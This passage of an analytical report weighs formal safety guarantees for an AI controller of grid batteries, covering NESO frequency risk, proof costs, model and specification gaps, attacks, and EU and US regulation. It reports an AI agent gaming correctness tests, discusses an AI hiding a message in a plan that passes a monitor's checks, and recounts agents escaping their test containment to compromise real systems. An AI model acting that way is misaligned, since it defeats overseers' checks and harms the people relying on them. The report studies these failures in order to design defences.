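A year earlier, NESO had estimated that, without extra response, grid frequency would fall below 49.2 Hz once in 27 years. The new estimate was once in 7.3 years, although the grid had not become less secure. Analysts had reviewed events from 2019 to 2024 and changed one input, the rate of large simultaneous failures, from once in 20 years to once in 1.3 years. According to the table, NESO would have to spend about £4.8 million a year on extra response to reduce the rate of falls below 49.2 Hz to once in 28 years.

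The figure for disconnections is less well supported. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) explains that six years of records suggest the largest simultaneous failure happens about once in 272 years. The model uses a more cautious rate of once in 30 years. Since such a failure would normally push the frequency below 48.8 Hz whatever the policy, the headline risk of one disconnection in 30 years comes almost entirely from that assumption. The risk would be several times lower with the estimated rate, but six years of data cannot really support either rate.

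The model has other margins. It starts every disturbance at 49.85 Hz, although the frequency is above that 99.4% of the time. If it started them at 49.9 Hz, NESO would have another 357 megawatts of response available. Buying that much would cost nearly £6 million a year at the price in the table. NESO also ignores the automatic help that newer generators and batteries must give in an emergency if they have power to spare, and it uses a deliberately low estimate of the inertia from customers' equipment. NESO acknowledges that an even lower estimate could raise costs for consumers.

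Each margin is reasonable alone, but together they make it hard to tell how safe the grid is, because the stated risk is neither a best estimate nor a proven upper limit. A quantitative safety guarantee would have the same problem if its modellers rounded every unknown upwards. Publishing two figures, one using best estimates and one including every margin, would help customers see what the caution costs them.

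Ofgem asked Keith Bell, a power systems professor at the University of Strathclyde, to examine the evidence. In *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, Bell (2026) supported weighing risk against cost and broadly agreed that the grid could run with less inertia. But he found that NESO had not explained its simulations and probabilities clearly enough to give others full confidence in the result. NESO's model uses a single frequency for the whole country, but after a real fault the frequency changes faster in some places than in others, and protective equipment can trip in one region and not in another. Bell considered this simplification acceptable if cautious assumptions compensated for the missing detail. He also recommended an industry-wide discussion of which combinations of probability and impact are acceptable.

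Ofgem declined to approve the report in December 2025 and asked for more evidence. NESO supplied it in March, along with a longer trial of at least ten weeks at 110 GVA·s before the move to 102. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) approved the policy on 28 May. The change should save £96 million a year, so if the savings were spread evenly, the five and a half months between the two decisions cost customers perhaps £44 million. That doesn't make the delay a mistake, because nobody could be sure in December that the evidence would hold up. But the estimate suggests that preparing clear evidence in advance can be worth tens of millions of pounds, even when the evidence doesn't change the policy.

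These figures will stand for a while. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026) moved the next report to April 2027.

The battery controller is limited to one failure in 10,000 years, while Britain accepts a modelled risk of disconnecting some customers about once in 30 years, over 300 times as often. A full national blackout is much worse than a first round of disconnections and deserves a stricter limit. But if a failure would only disconnect some customers, the public would gain little from a controller hundreds of times safer than the grid around it.

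### What a proof costs to write

The best-documented example of the labour that goes into a proof is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access). Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* that its 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what the specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day per line of code, compared with 2.2 person-years to design and write the kernel. The proof also exposed 144 defects, while earlier testing had found 16.

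Nine of the 20 person-years went on reusable tools and libraries. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about six person-years. At an assumed £150,000 per person-year, that would cost about £0.9 million, or 0.03% of a £3 billion balancing bill.

A grid guarantee would probably cost much more than seL4's. The seL4 team designed the kernel to be easy to verify, its specification was exact, and the proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly. A grid model has to include equipment from many owners, as well as weather and customers. Bell's review lists gaps in NESO's knowledge, including how much generation and storage is connected to each part of the local networks. Measuring that requires meters and fieldwork, which better proof techniques will not make cheaper.

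HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA started in 2012, showed how to protect a system without verifying all of its software. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt part of the helicopter's software on seL4 so that each component could reach only what it needed. Attackers who had the source code and control of one component could not reach the flight-critical software. The developers had left much of the ordinary software unverified and concentrated on the barriers around it.

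A verified backup controller saves effort in the same way, but HACMS aimed to keep intruders out and didn't limit the chance that an authorised component would make a bad decision.

AI is reducing the human work that proofs require. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Lin and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that a computer could check. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, 44% in a verified form of Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the models must supply more of the proof. On an older set of Dafny tasks that required only the proof, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

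Those results are a year old, so current models can probably do better. But the tasks were small programs with specifications already written, so the success rates don't translate directly into hours saved on a project like seL4, where a change in one property can break proofs throughout the system. A machine can also prove the wrong specification as easily as the right one, so experts still have to read the specification and compare the world model with the grid.

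Suppose a guarantee costs £20 million a year, including £12 million for writing proofs. If AI does 90% of that writing for almost nothing, the total falls by £10.8 million to £9.2 million. If conservatism costs 20% of a £300 million benefit, a tighter proof that lowers this to 16% saves £12 million. AI might therefore be worth at least as much for tightening proofs as for replacing the people who write them.

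### Proving it again after a change

The seL4 team also recorded how much effort changes took. A new function that combined a few existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. Adding interrupts and a new way of managing memory affected the whole kernel, and verifying it again took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about a third of the effort spent on verification up to then. The effort depended more on how many other parts relied on the changed code than on how much code changed.

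On the battery grid, retraining the AI need not require a new proof, because the guarantee depends on the monitor and the backup controller. Changes to the grid itself may require one. Replacing a battery with an identical one should be like the small function, but a new cable to another country could change the largest possible fault, and therefore every reserve calculation.

Engineers can reduce this work by proving the result for a range of grids, such as those with 250 to 400 batteries. They then have to cover the worst case in the range, which reduces performance somewhat today. NESO's inertia minimum, for example, allows for a loss of 1,800 megawatts because the Hinkley Point C nuclear station could cause a loss that large once it connects. For a loss of 1,400 megawatts, like the cable failure in EDF's scenario, the formula gives 70 GVA·s instead of 90, before adding the inertia lost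 with the source. Customers are paying for the extra inertia a little early so that the rule does not have to change later.

At a 3.5% discount rate, £20 million a year would pay for a project costing about £90 million every five years. If the grid changed enough to require the project every two years, the annual cost would be about £47 million.

### When the guarantee pays for itself

Whether all this is worth paying for depends on what the operator could do without a guarantee. The following inputs are illustrative:

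- autonomous AI saves £300 million a year;
- conservatism takes 20% of that, or £60 million;
- modelling, proof and monitoring cost £20 million a year;
- a serious failure costs £5 billion.

First suppose the regulator permits mainstream AI. The guarantee then costs the operator £80 million a year in total and has to prevent at least that much expected damage. If V is the AI's yearly saving, k the share lost to conservatism, G the cost of the guarantee and L the loss from a failure, it pays when

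reduction in yearly failure probability > (kV + G) / L

With these inputs, the right-hand side is 80/5,000, or 1.6 percentage points. For the guarantee to be worth its cost, the mainstream controller would have to cause about one more £5 billion failure every 62 years than the guaranteed controller.

If the regulator refuses mainstream AI and the alternative is present practice, the guarantee is worth the whole net benefit of £220 million a year, minus the cost of the remaining risk. At one failure in 10,000 years, that risk costs £0.5 million a year. At one in 100 years, it would cost £50 million a year and leave £170 million. In purely financial terms, present practice would become the better choice only if the added risk exceeded 4.4% a year.

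The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Reduction in failure probability needed | Equivalent to one failure fewer every | Value unlocked if mainstream AI is refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 points | 62 years | £220 million |
| Conservatism of 5% | 0.7 points | 143 years | £265 million |
| Conservatism of 40% | 2.8 points | 36 years | £160 million |
| Guarantee costs £100 million | 3.2 points | 31 years | £140 million |
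| AI saves only £50 million | 0.6 points | 167 years | £20 million |
| AI saves £1 billion | 4.4 points | 23 years | £780 million |
| Failure costs £500 million | 16 points | 6 years | £220 million |
| Failure costs £50 billion | 0.16 points | 625 years | £220 million |

Whether a guarantee is worth paying for depends mostly on the cost of a failure if mainstream AI is allowed, and on the AI's own saving if it is not. A guarantee is hard to justify financially over mainstream AI when a failure costs £500 million, because if a mainstream controller were bad enough to cause one every six years, its faults would probably show up in a trial. The guarantee is also harder to justify over mainstream AI when the AI is more valuable, as long as conservatism loses a fixed share of the saving, because the operator gives up more money.

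The 20% for conservatism is the most doubtful input. In Bertsimas and Sim's packing example, even full protection reduced the total value by only 5.5%, while in the reserve example a cautious assumption multiplied the cost by four. An operator could measure this share by running the AI in simulation with and without the proposed monitor before paying for a full guarantee.

The mainstream controller's failure probability can't be measured in the same way. By the 3/t rule, showing that it is below 1.6% a year would take about 187 years of operation without a failure, so the operator has to rely on judgement. Suppose engineers think the controller is either sound or has a hidden flaw that would cause a failure every ten years, and that a proof would rule the flaw out. If they put the chance of the flaw at 20%, the expected failure probability is 2% a year and the guarantee is worth buying. The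 break-even chance is 16%, and two competent teams could easily make estimates on opposite sides of it.

If British safety law applied a disproportion factor of 5, the required reduction would drop from 1.6 percentage points to 0.32, or one failure prevented every 312 years, and the guarantee could become compulsory.

That would apply only if no cheaper safeguard were adequate. Suppose fixed limits on the AI's actions give up 10% of the savings, or £30 million a year, and reduce the failure risk to 0.5% a year, for an expected loss of £25 million a year. The limits would then cost £55 million a year, compared with £80.5 million for the guarantee and its remaining risk. On cost alone, the operator should choose the limits.

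Decision support can also reduce the value of the guarantee where the regulator forbids autonomous mainstream AI. If an AI that only advises captures 60% of the £300 million, the guarantee adds £40 million a year instead of £220 million. If it captures more than about 73%, the guarantee adds nothing. The operator can also have the advice this year, whereas each year spent waiting for a guarantee worth £220 million a year costs as much as 11 years of modelling and proof.

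## What can still go wrong when the proof is correct?

An operator could pay for a guarantee backed by a correct proof and still have a blackout. The proof shows that harm is rare in the world model, so it gives no protection against anything the modellers left out or got wrong. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes this criticism at length. One of its examples is the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its landing software was free of internal bugs, but nobody had proved that the landing would succeed, and a defective transistor could still have ruined it.

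Nora Ammann, replying to Dickson and other critics in "In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI", accepts that a guarantee is only about a model but rejects the conclusion that this makes it useless. Dickson also took the advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe pointed out in an online reply to Dickson that the specification can itself include a probability of harm.

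### The relay nobody modelled

Suppose the battery fleet has a valid certificate that the chance of the frequency leaving its safe range is at most one in a million per year. The world model includes the batteries, the weather, demand and the failure rates of power stations. It leaves out the protection relays at the battery sites, automatic switches that disconnect equipment when a measurement looks like a local fault. At 100 sites the relay trips if the frequency changes faster than 0.3 hertz per second, and at the other 200 it trips at 0.5.

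One evening, each battery is supplying 5 megawatts when a power station producing 1.4 gigawatts fails. The grid has 90 GVA·s of inertia left.

1. The frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1.4 / (2 × 90), or 0.39 hertz per second.
2. The 100 sensitive relays trip and remove another 500 megawatts, so the fall speeds up to 0.53 hertz per second.
3. The other 200 relays trip. The grid has now lost 2.9 gigawatts, and the frequency is falling at 0.81 hertz per second.
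4. At that rate, it drops below 49.5 Hz in little more than half a second.

The controller followed its rules, and the proof contains no error. But if a loss this large happens on average once in ten years while the batteries are discharging, the real chance of leaving the safe range is nearly 10% a year, almost 100,000 times the proven bound.

Let p be the proven bound and q the probability that, during the year, the model turns out to be wrong in a way that defeats the proof. Then

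P(harm in the real world) ≤ p + q

With p at one in a million and q at 1%, the total is 1.0001%, and making the proof a thousand times stricter would barely change it. An operator who wants a limit of one in 10,000 therefore needs evidence that q is also below one in 10,000, which better mathematics can't provide.

### What a wider model would catch

Ammann's main answer is that a model need not be exact. If it includes every way the real system might behave, even alongside many ways it never will, a proof about the model also holds for the real system. For example, the modeller could assume that after a fault each battery delivers anything from zero to 5 megawatts. Zero covers the relay, even if nobody thought of relays, as well as fires and cut cables. This also answers Dickson's objection that nobody can measure the starting conditions completely, because the proof can hold for a range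 of them.

If the modellers assume that all 300 batteries might deliver nothing, the operator can't rely on the fleet and has to keep the gas plants running. If they assume that at most 30 will fail together, the proof covers a loss of 150 megawatts, but the sensitive relays alone remove 500. Somebody has to choose this limit, and will probably base it on known kinds of failure.

A runtime monitor can catch some of what the model leaves out. It would detect batteries gradually losing capacity, because the measurements would drift from the predictions. The relay, however, does nothing on ordinary days, so the data fit the model until the emergency has begun. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of AI in physical machines, also describes how safety checks added to a learned controller get worse in the same unfamiliar conditions that cause trouble for the controller.

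Ammann gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play in a simulation that represented the soft rubber on the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. This shows that a simple model can support good performance, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because the robot loses only a point when the approximation fails.

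Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Simulations and written safety arguments do depend on such beliefs, but field tests include the real relays whether or not anyone has thought of them. A small sample of sites is enough to find the most dangerous flaws, which are the ones many sites share. If a third of all sites had the sensitive relay, and engineers fed a fake frequency drop to the equipment at 20 randomly chosen sites, the probability of missing it would be only about 0.03%.

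Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that using a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people examined the threats directly. For the battery fleet, examining the threats and checking the model overlap a good deal. Engineers who asked what could disconnect 100 batteries at once would probably find the relays even without a proof, but having to write down how each battery behaves after a fault might prompt them to ask.

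He also considers even small language models far too big to verify. Ammann largely agrees, but her approach checks the AI's proposed actions rather than its internal workings. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives theoretical limits on certifying that an AI complies with a policy, and also suggests checking individual outputs instead of describing all valid behaviour. Developers must still build the world model, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes models with formal guarantees as challenging to construct.

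### When the specification is wrong

Suppose 20 of the batteries also provide emergency power for hospitals, but the specification only limits the grid's frequency. After a fault, the controller discharges every battery and keeps the frequency safe. A local line then fails, and a hospital that needs 2 megawatts for four hours has only half a megawatt-hour left in its battery, enough for 15 minutes. The model was accurate and the proof was correct, but the specification contained no rule about hospitals.

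Gaps in the specification are more dangerous when the controller maximises revenue, because exploiting them can raise revenue. If the rule is to stay above 49.5 Hz, the controller might let the frequency sit at 49.6 Hz for hours to save energy, which leaves little room for the next fault. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if a powerful AI is optimising against it.

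*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes a real case in which an AI agent was asked to speed up a program that stores values for its users. The agent's version ran six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it regenerated the values on demand instead of storing them, which worked because the values in the tests were predictable. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought to write down that the program must store what its users supply.

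One argument is that nobody can certify a specification as complete in an open and changing world. People often recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can state the rule against it. They also change their minds as they watch a system work. For example, a company may realise that large refunds need a person's approval only after an AI has paid one.

Experience with verified software supports the concern about specifications, but also shows that proofs can reduce bugs. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the known bugs in CompCert, a program that translates source code into machine instructions and comes with a proof. All of them were in the specification or in unverified code that the proof relied on, and there were far fewer than in ordinary compilers. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found serious errors in the specifications of verified code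 from Amazon's cloud business. Some had lasted for years, and in one case a simplified stand-in for another piece of code had hidden a mistake.

Ammann replies that the specification only has to define the conditions the system must avoid, not everything people want, and that AI can help by searching for surprising cases that the rules permit. But Krentsel and colleagues point out that adding AI reviewers doesn't remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete documents. A reviewer with only the grid's technical data would not know which batteries serve hospitals, but a hospital's facilities manager would. In the revised thesis of 2026, Ammann accepts that trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over more of the proof work, and the thesis includes funding for tools to help people examine them.

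Krentsel and colleagues want developers to keep revising the specification as they see how the system behaves in use. This suits a storage program, where the first bad result may do very little harm. On a power grid, the first sign that the specification is missing a rule could be a hospital without power, so the operator would need to run drills with hospitals before the controller goes live.

### Attacks, and a boundary that failed

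Guarantees based on failure rates assume that failures are accidental, but an attacker can choose when and where they happen. Suppose three sensors measure the energy in a group of batteries, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong on a given day. If their faults are independent, the chance that all three are wrong on the same day is one in a billion. That figure no longer applies if an attacker controls the network carrying the readings and can falsify all three together. The monitor could then calculate that the batteries hold 300 megawatt-hours when they hold only 200, and approve sales based on the higher figure.

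Attackers can break into a system whose software has been proved correct by exploiting physical properties of its hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this has already happened to some formally verified systems. They propose building systems from simple verified components, including sensors that reveal tampering. Steve Omohundro, a co-author, acknowledged in the discussion under Ammann's reply that proofs against physical attacks would have to go beyond today's common practice.

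Dickson also asked how anyone could know that a machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann proposes using cryptography to tie a certificate to a particular machine, and hardware that can show it has not been altered. Her 2026 thesis still lists this as an open problem.

Proofs are a more convincing defence when they cover only software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that verification cannot eliminate every risk but can remove entire classes of vulnerability, so engineers do not have to fix each vulnerability separately. An operator could therefore benefit from verified control software even without trusting a proof about the whole grid.

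The AI could also be the attacker, for example by hiding a message in a plan that passes every check. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the approved plan is the only acceptable one. The AI could then only submit that plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit. With ten settings for each of 300 batteries, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible plans, many of them safe, so the operator would need another rule to pick one, such as "the cheapest safe plan, with ties broken by battery number".

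Krentsel and colleagues recount that in July 2026, AI agents working on cybersecurity tests escaped the environment that the testers had relied on to contain them, reached the internet and compromised systems in real use. A world model for the battery controller would similarly assume that the controller can affect only the batteries. If the controller's computer has a forgotten connection to another part of the operator's network, the proof does not cover anything the controller does there.

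The agents in that incident were not controllers under a quantitative guarantee. A controller that only outputs 300 numbers a minute has far fewer ways to cause trouble than an agent that writes and runs its own programs, but the operator should still test such a boundary before the proof relies on it.

### One mistake in ten regions

Suppose ten regional grids each have an AI controller, and the country can cope if two of them fail in the same storm but not if three do. Each controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a severe storm. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least three fail together is about

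120 × (1/1,000)³

because there are 120 ways to choose three regions out of ten. That is roughly one in 8 million. But if the controllers run the same software, some failures will have a common cause that affects all ten.

| Assumption | Chance that at least three regions fail in a storm |
|---|---|
| All failures independent | 1 in 8 million |
| 1% of each controller's failure risk is a fault shared by all ten | 1 in 99,000 |
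| 10% of that risk is shared | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nothing known about how failures are related | Up to 1 in 300 |

A shared fault that accounts for only 1% of the risk makes the national failure more than 80 times as likely. The last row is the strongest bound provable from the ten individual guarantees alone. On average, 0.01 controllers fail per storm, so three or more can fail in at most one storm in 300.

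Dalrymple and colleagues state that multiplying failure rates requires independence. They also list as an advantage that developers can reuse specifications and verification methods, which spreads the cost over many systems. Ammann includes world models among the things that can be reused. This reuse creates a conflict between cost and safety, because if all ten regions use a world model that omits the relays, all ten certificates are wrong for the same reason.

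The operator could verify the ten regions as one system, with shared faults included in the world model, but the proof would be larger and would cover only the shared faults that somebody has identified. A cheaper precaution is to update one region at a time and wait a few weeks before the next, so that a bad update shows up while nine regions still have the old version. Staggering updates does not help with an error that was there from the start. To guard against that kind of error, the backup controllers need different software and a separately built world model, which gives up part of the saving from reuse.

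### Taking over in time

In the relay example, the frequency would reach 49.5 Hz about 1.3 seconds after the power station fails, even without the relays. That is too fast for a person to intervene. Suppose the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to detect the problem, the switch to the backup controller takes 0.2 seconds, and the batteries take 0.5 seconds to respond. That leaves 0.3 seconds, so a communication delay of 0.4 seconds would make the response too late.

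Ammann relies on the monitor to switch to the backup early enough for it to recover the system. This is a sound approach as long as the delays in the world model are accurate and the backup works.

A backup that rarely runs may have broken without anyone noticing. If hidden faults occur at a rate of λ a year and engineers test the backup every T years, the chance that it is broken when needed is about

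λT/2

because a fault arises, on average, halfway between two tests. With one hidden fault every ten years, annual tests leave a 5% chance that the backup is broken, and monthly tests leave about 0.4%. The earlier target, at most one failure in 5,000 uses, would require a test every day and a half.

The operator could meet that target by letting the backup run the fleet for an hour each day. If the AI saves £300 million a year compared with the backup, spread evenly over the day, this would cost £12.5 million a year.

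Staff also get less practice at taking over as the AI becomes more reliable. Slower failures, such as reserve running down over an hour, give them time to act, but that time helps only if they still know what to do. If the AI hands over to people once every two years and the control room has five shift teams, each team would face a real handover about once in ten years, and some staff would never see one.

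Simulator exercises help, but engineers usually build the simulators from the same description of the grid as the world model, so the hidden relays would be missing from both. A monthly shift without the AI would give staff practice on the real system. They could not set 300 batteries by hand every minute, so they would have to learn to supervise a simpler controller.

### Compared with today's control room

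People and existing automation also fail, and there is seldom a proven bound on how often. Dalrymple writes that grid operators lack a detailed sense of how close they are to a blackout, and that they and their automatic systems can miss subtle warning signs. The Iberian grid collapsed under conventional control. Today's operators also depend on imperfect models, as Bell's criticism of NESO's frequency model showed.

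Suppose control-room mistakes cause a national blackout once in 50 years, a risk of 2% a year. An AI controller with a proven bound of one in a million and a 1% chance of a fatal gap in its model would have a risk of at most about 1%. The real risk could be 10,000 times the proven bound, and the country would still have half as many blackouts from this cause. So a gap between model and reality is a good reason to distrust the bound, but not in itself a reason to prefer current practice. However, the AI could be worse if the chance of a fatal gap were above 2%, and nobody can measure that chance precisely.

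Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the guaranteed-safe framework was drafted but did not accept its core claims. In a comment under Ammann's reply, he called the approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it lost him a bet. Another commenter thought this unfair because the framework was less than a year old and ARIA was funding projects that could test it. ARIA's applications work now starts with cybersecurity, and Ammann's 2026 thesis defers work on physical systems such as energy until the tools mature.

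Control rooms often hold more reserve than their calculations require, which protects the grid against problems that no model includes. With another 600 megawatts of fast response, the grid in the relay example might have replaced the first lost 500 megawatts before the other relays tripped. An operator who cut this reserve because of a proof that it was unnecessary would save money but lose the protection. Mainstream AI creates the same risk whenever it persuades an operator to hold less reserve.

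Dalrymple and colleagues point to bridges as evidence that theory makes engineering safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. But bridge builders also make their structures stronger than the calculations require. A grid operator with a certificate could likewise keep some of the reserve that the proof shows is unnecessary.

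## What do the law and regulators require?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the rules for British and American power grids require an operator to prove a probability bound for an AI controller. They don't forbid such evidence either, and regulators already accept calculated probabilities for some purposes. For example, when Ofgem approved NESO's lower inertia limit in May 2026, it relied partly on modelled estimates of how often grid frequency would fall too far.

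### When the EU treats AI as a safety component

The AI Act is binding law. It allows "high-risk" AI but imposes extra duties on the firms that supply and use it. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including AI meant as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component on 27 July 2026. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely to optimise performance, outside any safety function, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

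The battery controller's main purpose is optimisation, both to earn money and to balance supply with demand, but it seems to qualify as a safety component anyway because its failure could cause a blackout. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) suggest otherwise, because their test for infrastructure is mainly whether the AI directly protects the physical integrity of the system. The Act's recital 55, an explanatory passage reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, also describes safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function". Unlike a fire alarm, an AI that the grid depends on every minute does not fit that description.

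A literal reading would put heavier duties on an AI alarm than on the AI running the grid. A court would probably resist that reading, because lawmakers added the rule about dangerous failures to the Act itself two months after the Commission published its draft. The examples in the draft do not settle the question.

| AI system | High-risk in the draft? | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
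| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It concerns critical functions |
| Warns the control centre of a coming outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and staff decide what to do |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to harm, although an error can affect stability |
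| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Monitors water pressure | Yes | It has a safety function in drinking-water supply |

None of the electricity examples is an AI that dispatches power stations or batteries. The traffic-light example is the closest comparison. The Commission excludes a similar system that only analyses traffic flow, which suggests that an AI that acts on the grid is more likely to be high-risk than one that only informs the control room.

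The classification depends on what the AI is for, so having a person approve its decisions would not by itself change the classification. A supplier can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but the Commission says that requiring human sign-off is not enough to qualify.

A backup can matter more, because the draft tells assessors to consider whether a redundant system would prevent the harm if the AI failed. An operator with a verified backup controller could therefore argue that its main AI is not a safety component, and so avoid the high-risk duties. This is the closest the EU rules come to rewarding the design that ARIA proposed, though the operator would benefit without proving any quantitative guarantee about the backup. A backup that itself used AI would probably be high-risk, but one that ran on hand-written rules would generally fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

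The European Commission also limits this category to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical, so the same controller could be high-risk at one storage company and not at another. Suppliers may not know which customers have been identified, because that status can be confidential. The Commission therefore suggests that customers write the high-risk requirements into their contracts.

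The guidelines are still a draft. Consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026). The final version will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

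### What a high-risk supplier must show

The risk-management duty comes closest to requiring a probability bound. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the supplier to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and keep reviewing them for as long as the AI is in use. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The supplier must also test the AI before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

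The Act does not set these thresholds. Suppose the grid has ten serious faults a year, and the supplier of the battery controller wants to show that it causes a blackout at most once in 10,000 years. The controller may then fail at most once in 100,000 faults. To support that claim with 95% confidence under the 3/t rule, applied to faults instead of hours, it would have to handle 300,000 independent simulated faults without a failure. A supplier that chose a limit of one blackout in 100 years would need only 3,000. Both suppliers could call their threshold appropriate, and a national authority would have to decide whether it agreed.

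A certificate could support the supplier's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it would not replace the tests. An independent body might not examine the certificate, because the Act lets suppliers of infrastructure AI under Annex III assess their own compliance. An operator who wants an independent check of the world model will have to arrange it.

The Act also leaves unclear how much a supplier must spend on reducing risk. It requires reduction "as far as technically feasible", which could mean almost regardless of cost, but only for risks that design or information can reasonably reduce. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading the Act's idea of acceptable risk together with Britain's ALARP test, which would let the supplier refuse precautions of grossly disproportionate cost.

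The European Commission's *Article 15* sets a less exact duty on accuracy. The AI must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the supplier must state its accuracy in the instructions. For a demand forecaster, that could be an average error in megawatts. Accuracy is harder to define for a controller, because two very different battery schedules can be equally good. The text mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. If the AI keeps learning in service, the supplier must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data for later decisions.

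Technical standards are supposed to make these duties concrete. A firm that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and that the EU had published only one such standard. That standard covers quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), so following it gives no presumption of compliance with the requirements on risk or accuracy. The German engineering association VDE describes a planned risk-management standard, EN 18228, that ranks inherently safe design above protective measures and puts warnings to users last. That order would favour fixed limits on the controller's actions over a manual telling staff when to intervene.

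### Does human oversight rule out autonomy?

The oversight duty allows autonomous control as this report defines it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to monitor high-risk AI, override its output and stop it. The measures must suit the risk, the context and the AI's level of autonomy. The AI Act does not require people to confirm each result when AI controls a power grid. It requires this only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm each result.

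It does rule out a controller that nobody supervises or that nobody can stop. Stopping must also leave the system "in a safe state". On the battery grid, a button that cut off all 300 batteries would not meet this requirement, so the button would have to hand control to the backup.

The requirement that people can oversee the AI effectively is harder to meet when the AI makes decisions in under a second. No dispatcher can reverse a command within the 1.3 seconds that the frequency might take to leave its safe range. Staff could instead set the limits beforehand, watch how much energy the batteries hold, and switch to the backup if the AI behaves oddly over several minutes. This seems a reasonable way to meet the duty, because the Act requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", but no court has ruled on whether it is enough.

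A certificate could also help meet the part of the duty that requires supervisors to understand what the AI can and cannot do. With a list of the assumptions behind the proof, they would know when to stop relying on it. They would still need a readable version, because a control-room engineer cannot study a set of probability distributions during a storm.

### Why 2 December 2027 matters

The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed the delay on late standards but set fixed dates, so the duties will apply whether or not the standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

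A high-risk system already on the market or in service before the deadline comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule covers systems for public authorities. A battery controller that enters service in November 2027 could run for years without meeting the Act's requirements. Its supplier would have a reason to avoid major design changes, including the addition of a new safety monitor. Routine retraining might not count as a design change, but that probably depends on how much the AI's behaviour can change.

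### American grids and the guidance on operational technology

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with other American agencies and partners from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The document is guidance, so operators do not have to follow it.

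CISA and its partners want operators to first decide whether AI is the right tool, then test it away from live equipment, keep people involved in important decisions, and make sure the plant can fail safely without it. They strongly advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. The guidance doesn't set a failure rate or describe a proof that would justify removing human involvement. An operator following it closely would start with decision support.

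The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the standards for the American grid, which become mandatory once the federal energy regulator approves them. They require grid operators to keep power flows within limits and to staff real-time control positions with certified people, but those people don't have to approve every automatic action. An AI could therefore adjust batteries under a certified person's supervision, but a certificate for the AI would not exempt the grid operator from staffing the control room.

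Many American regions already plan their power supply using probability, building enough generating capacity to keep shortages to about one day in ten years. This target covers the whole power system, and planners apply it using models of demand and power station failures. Regulators who accept such calculations could hardly reject a probability bound in principle, though they might well doubt the model behind it.

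### The British safety case

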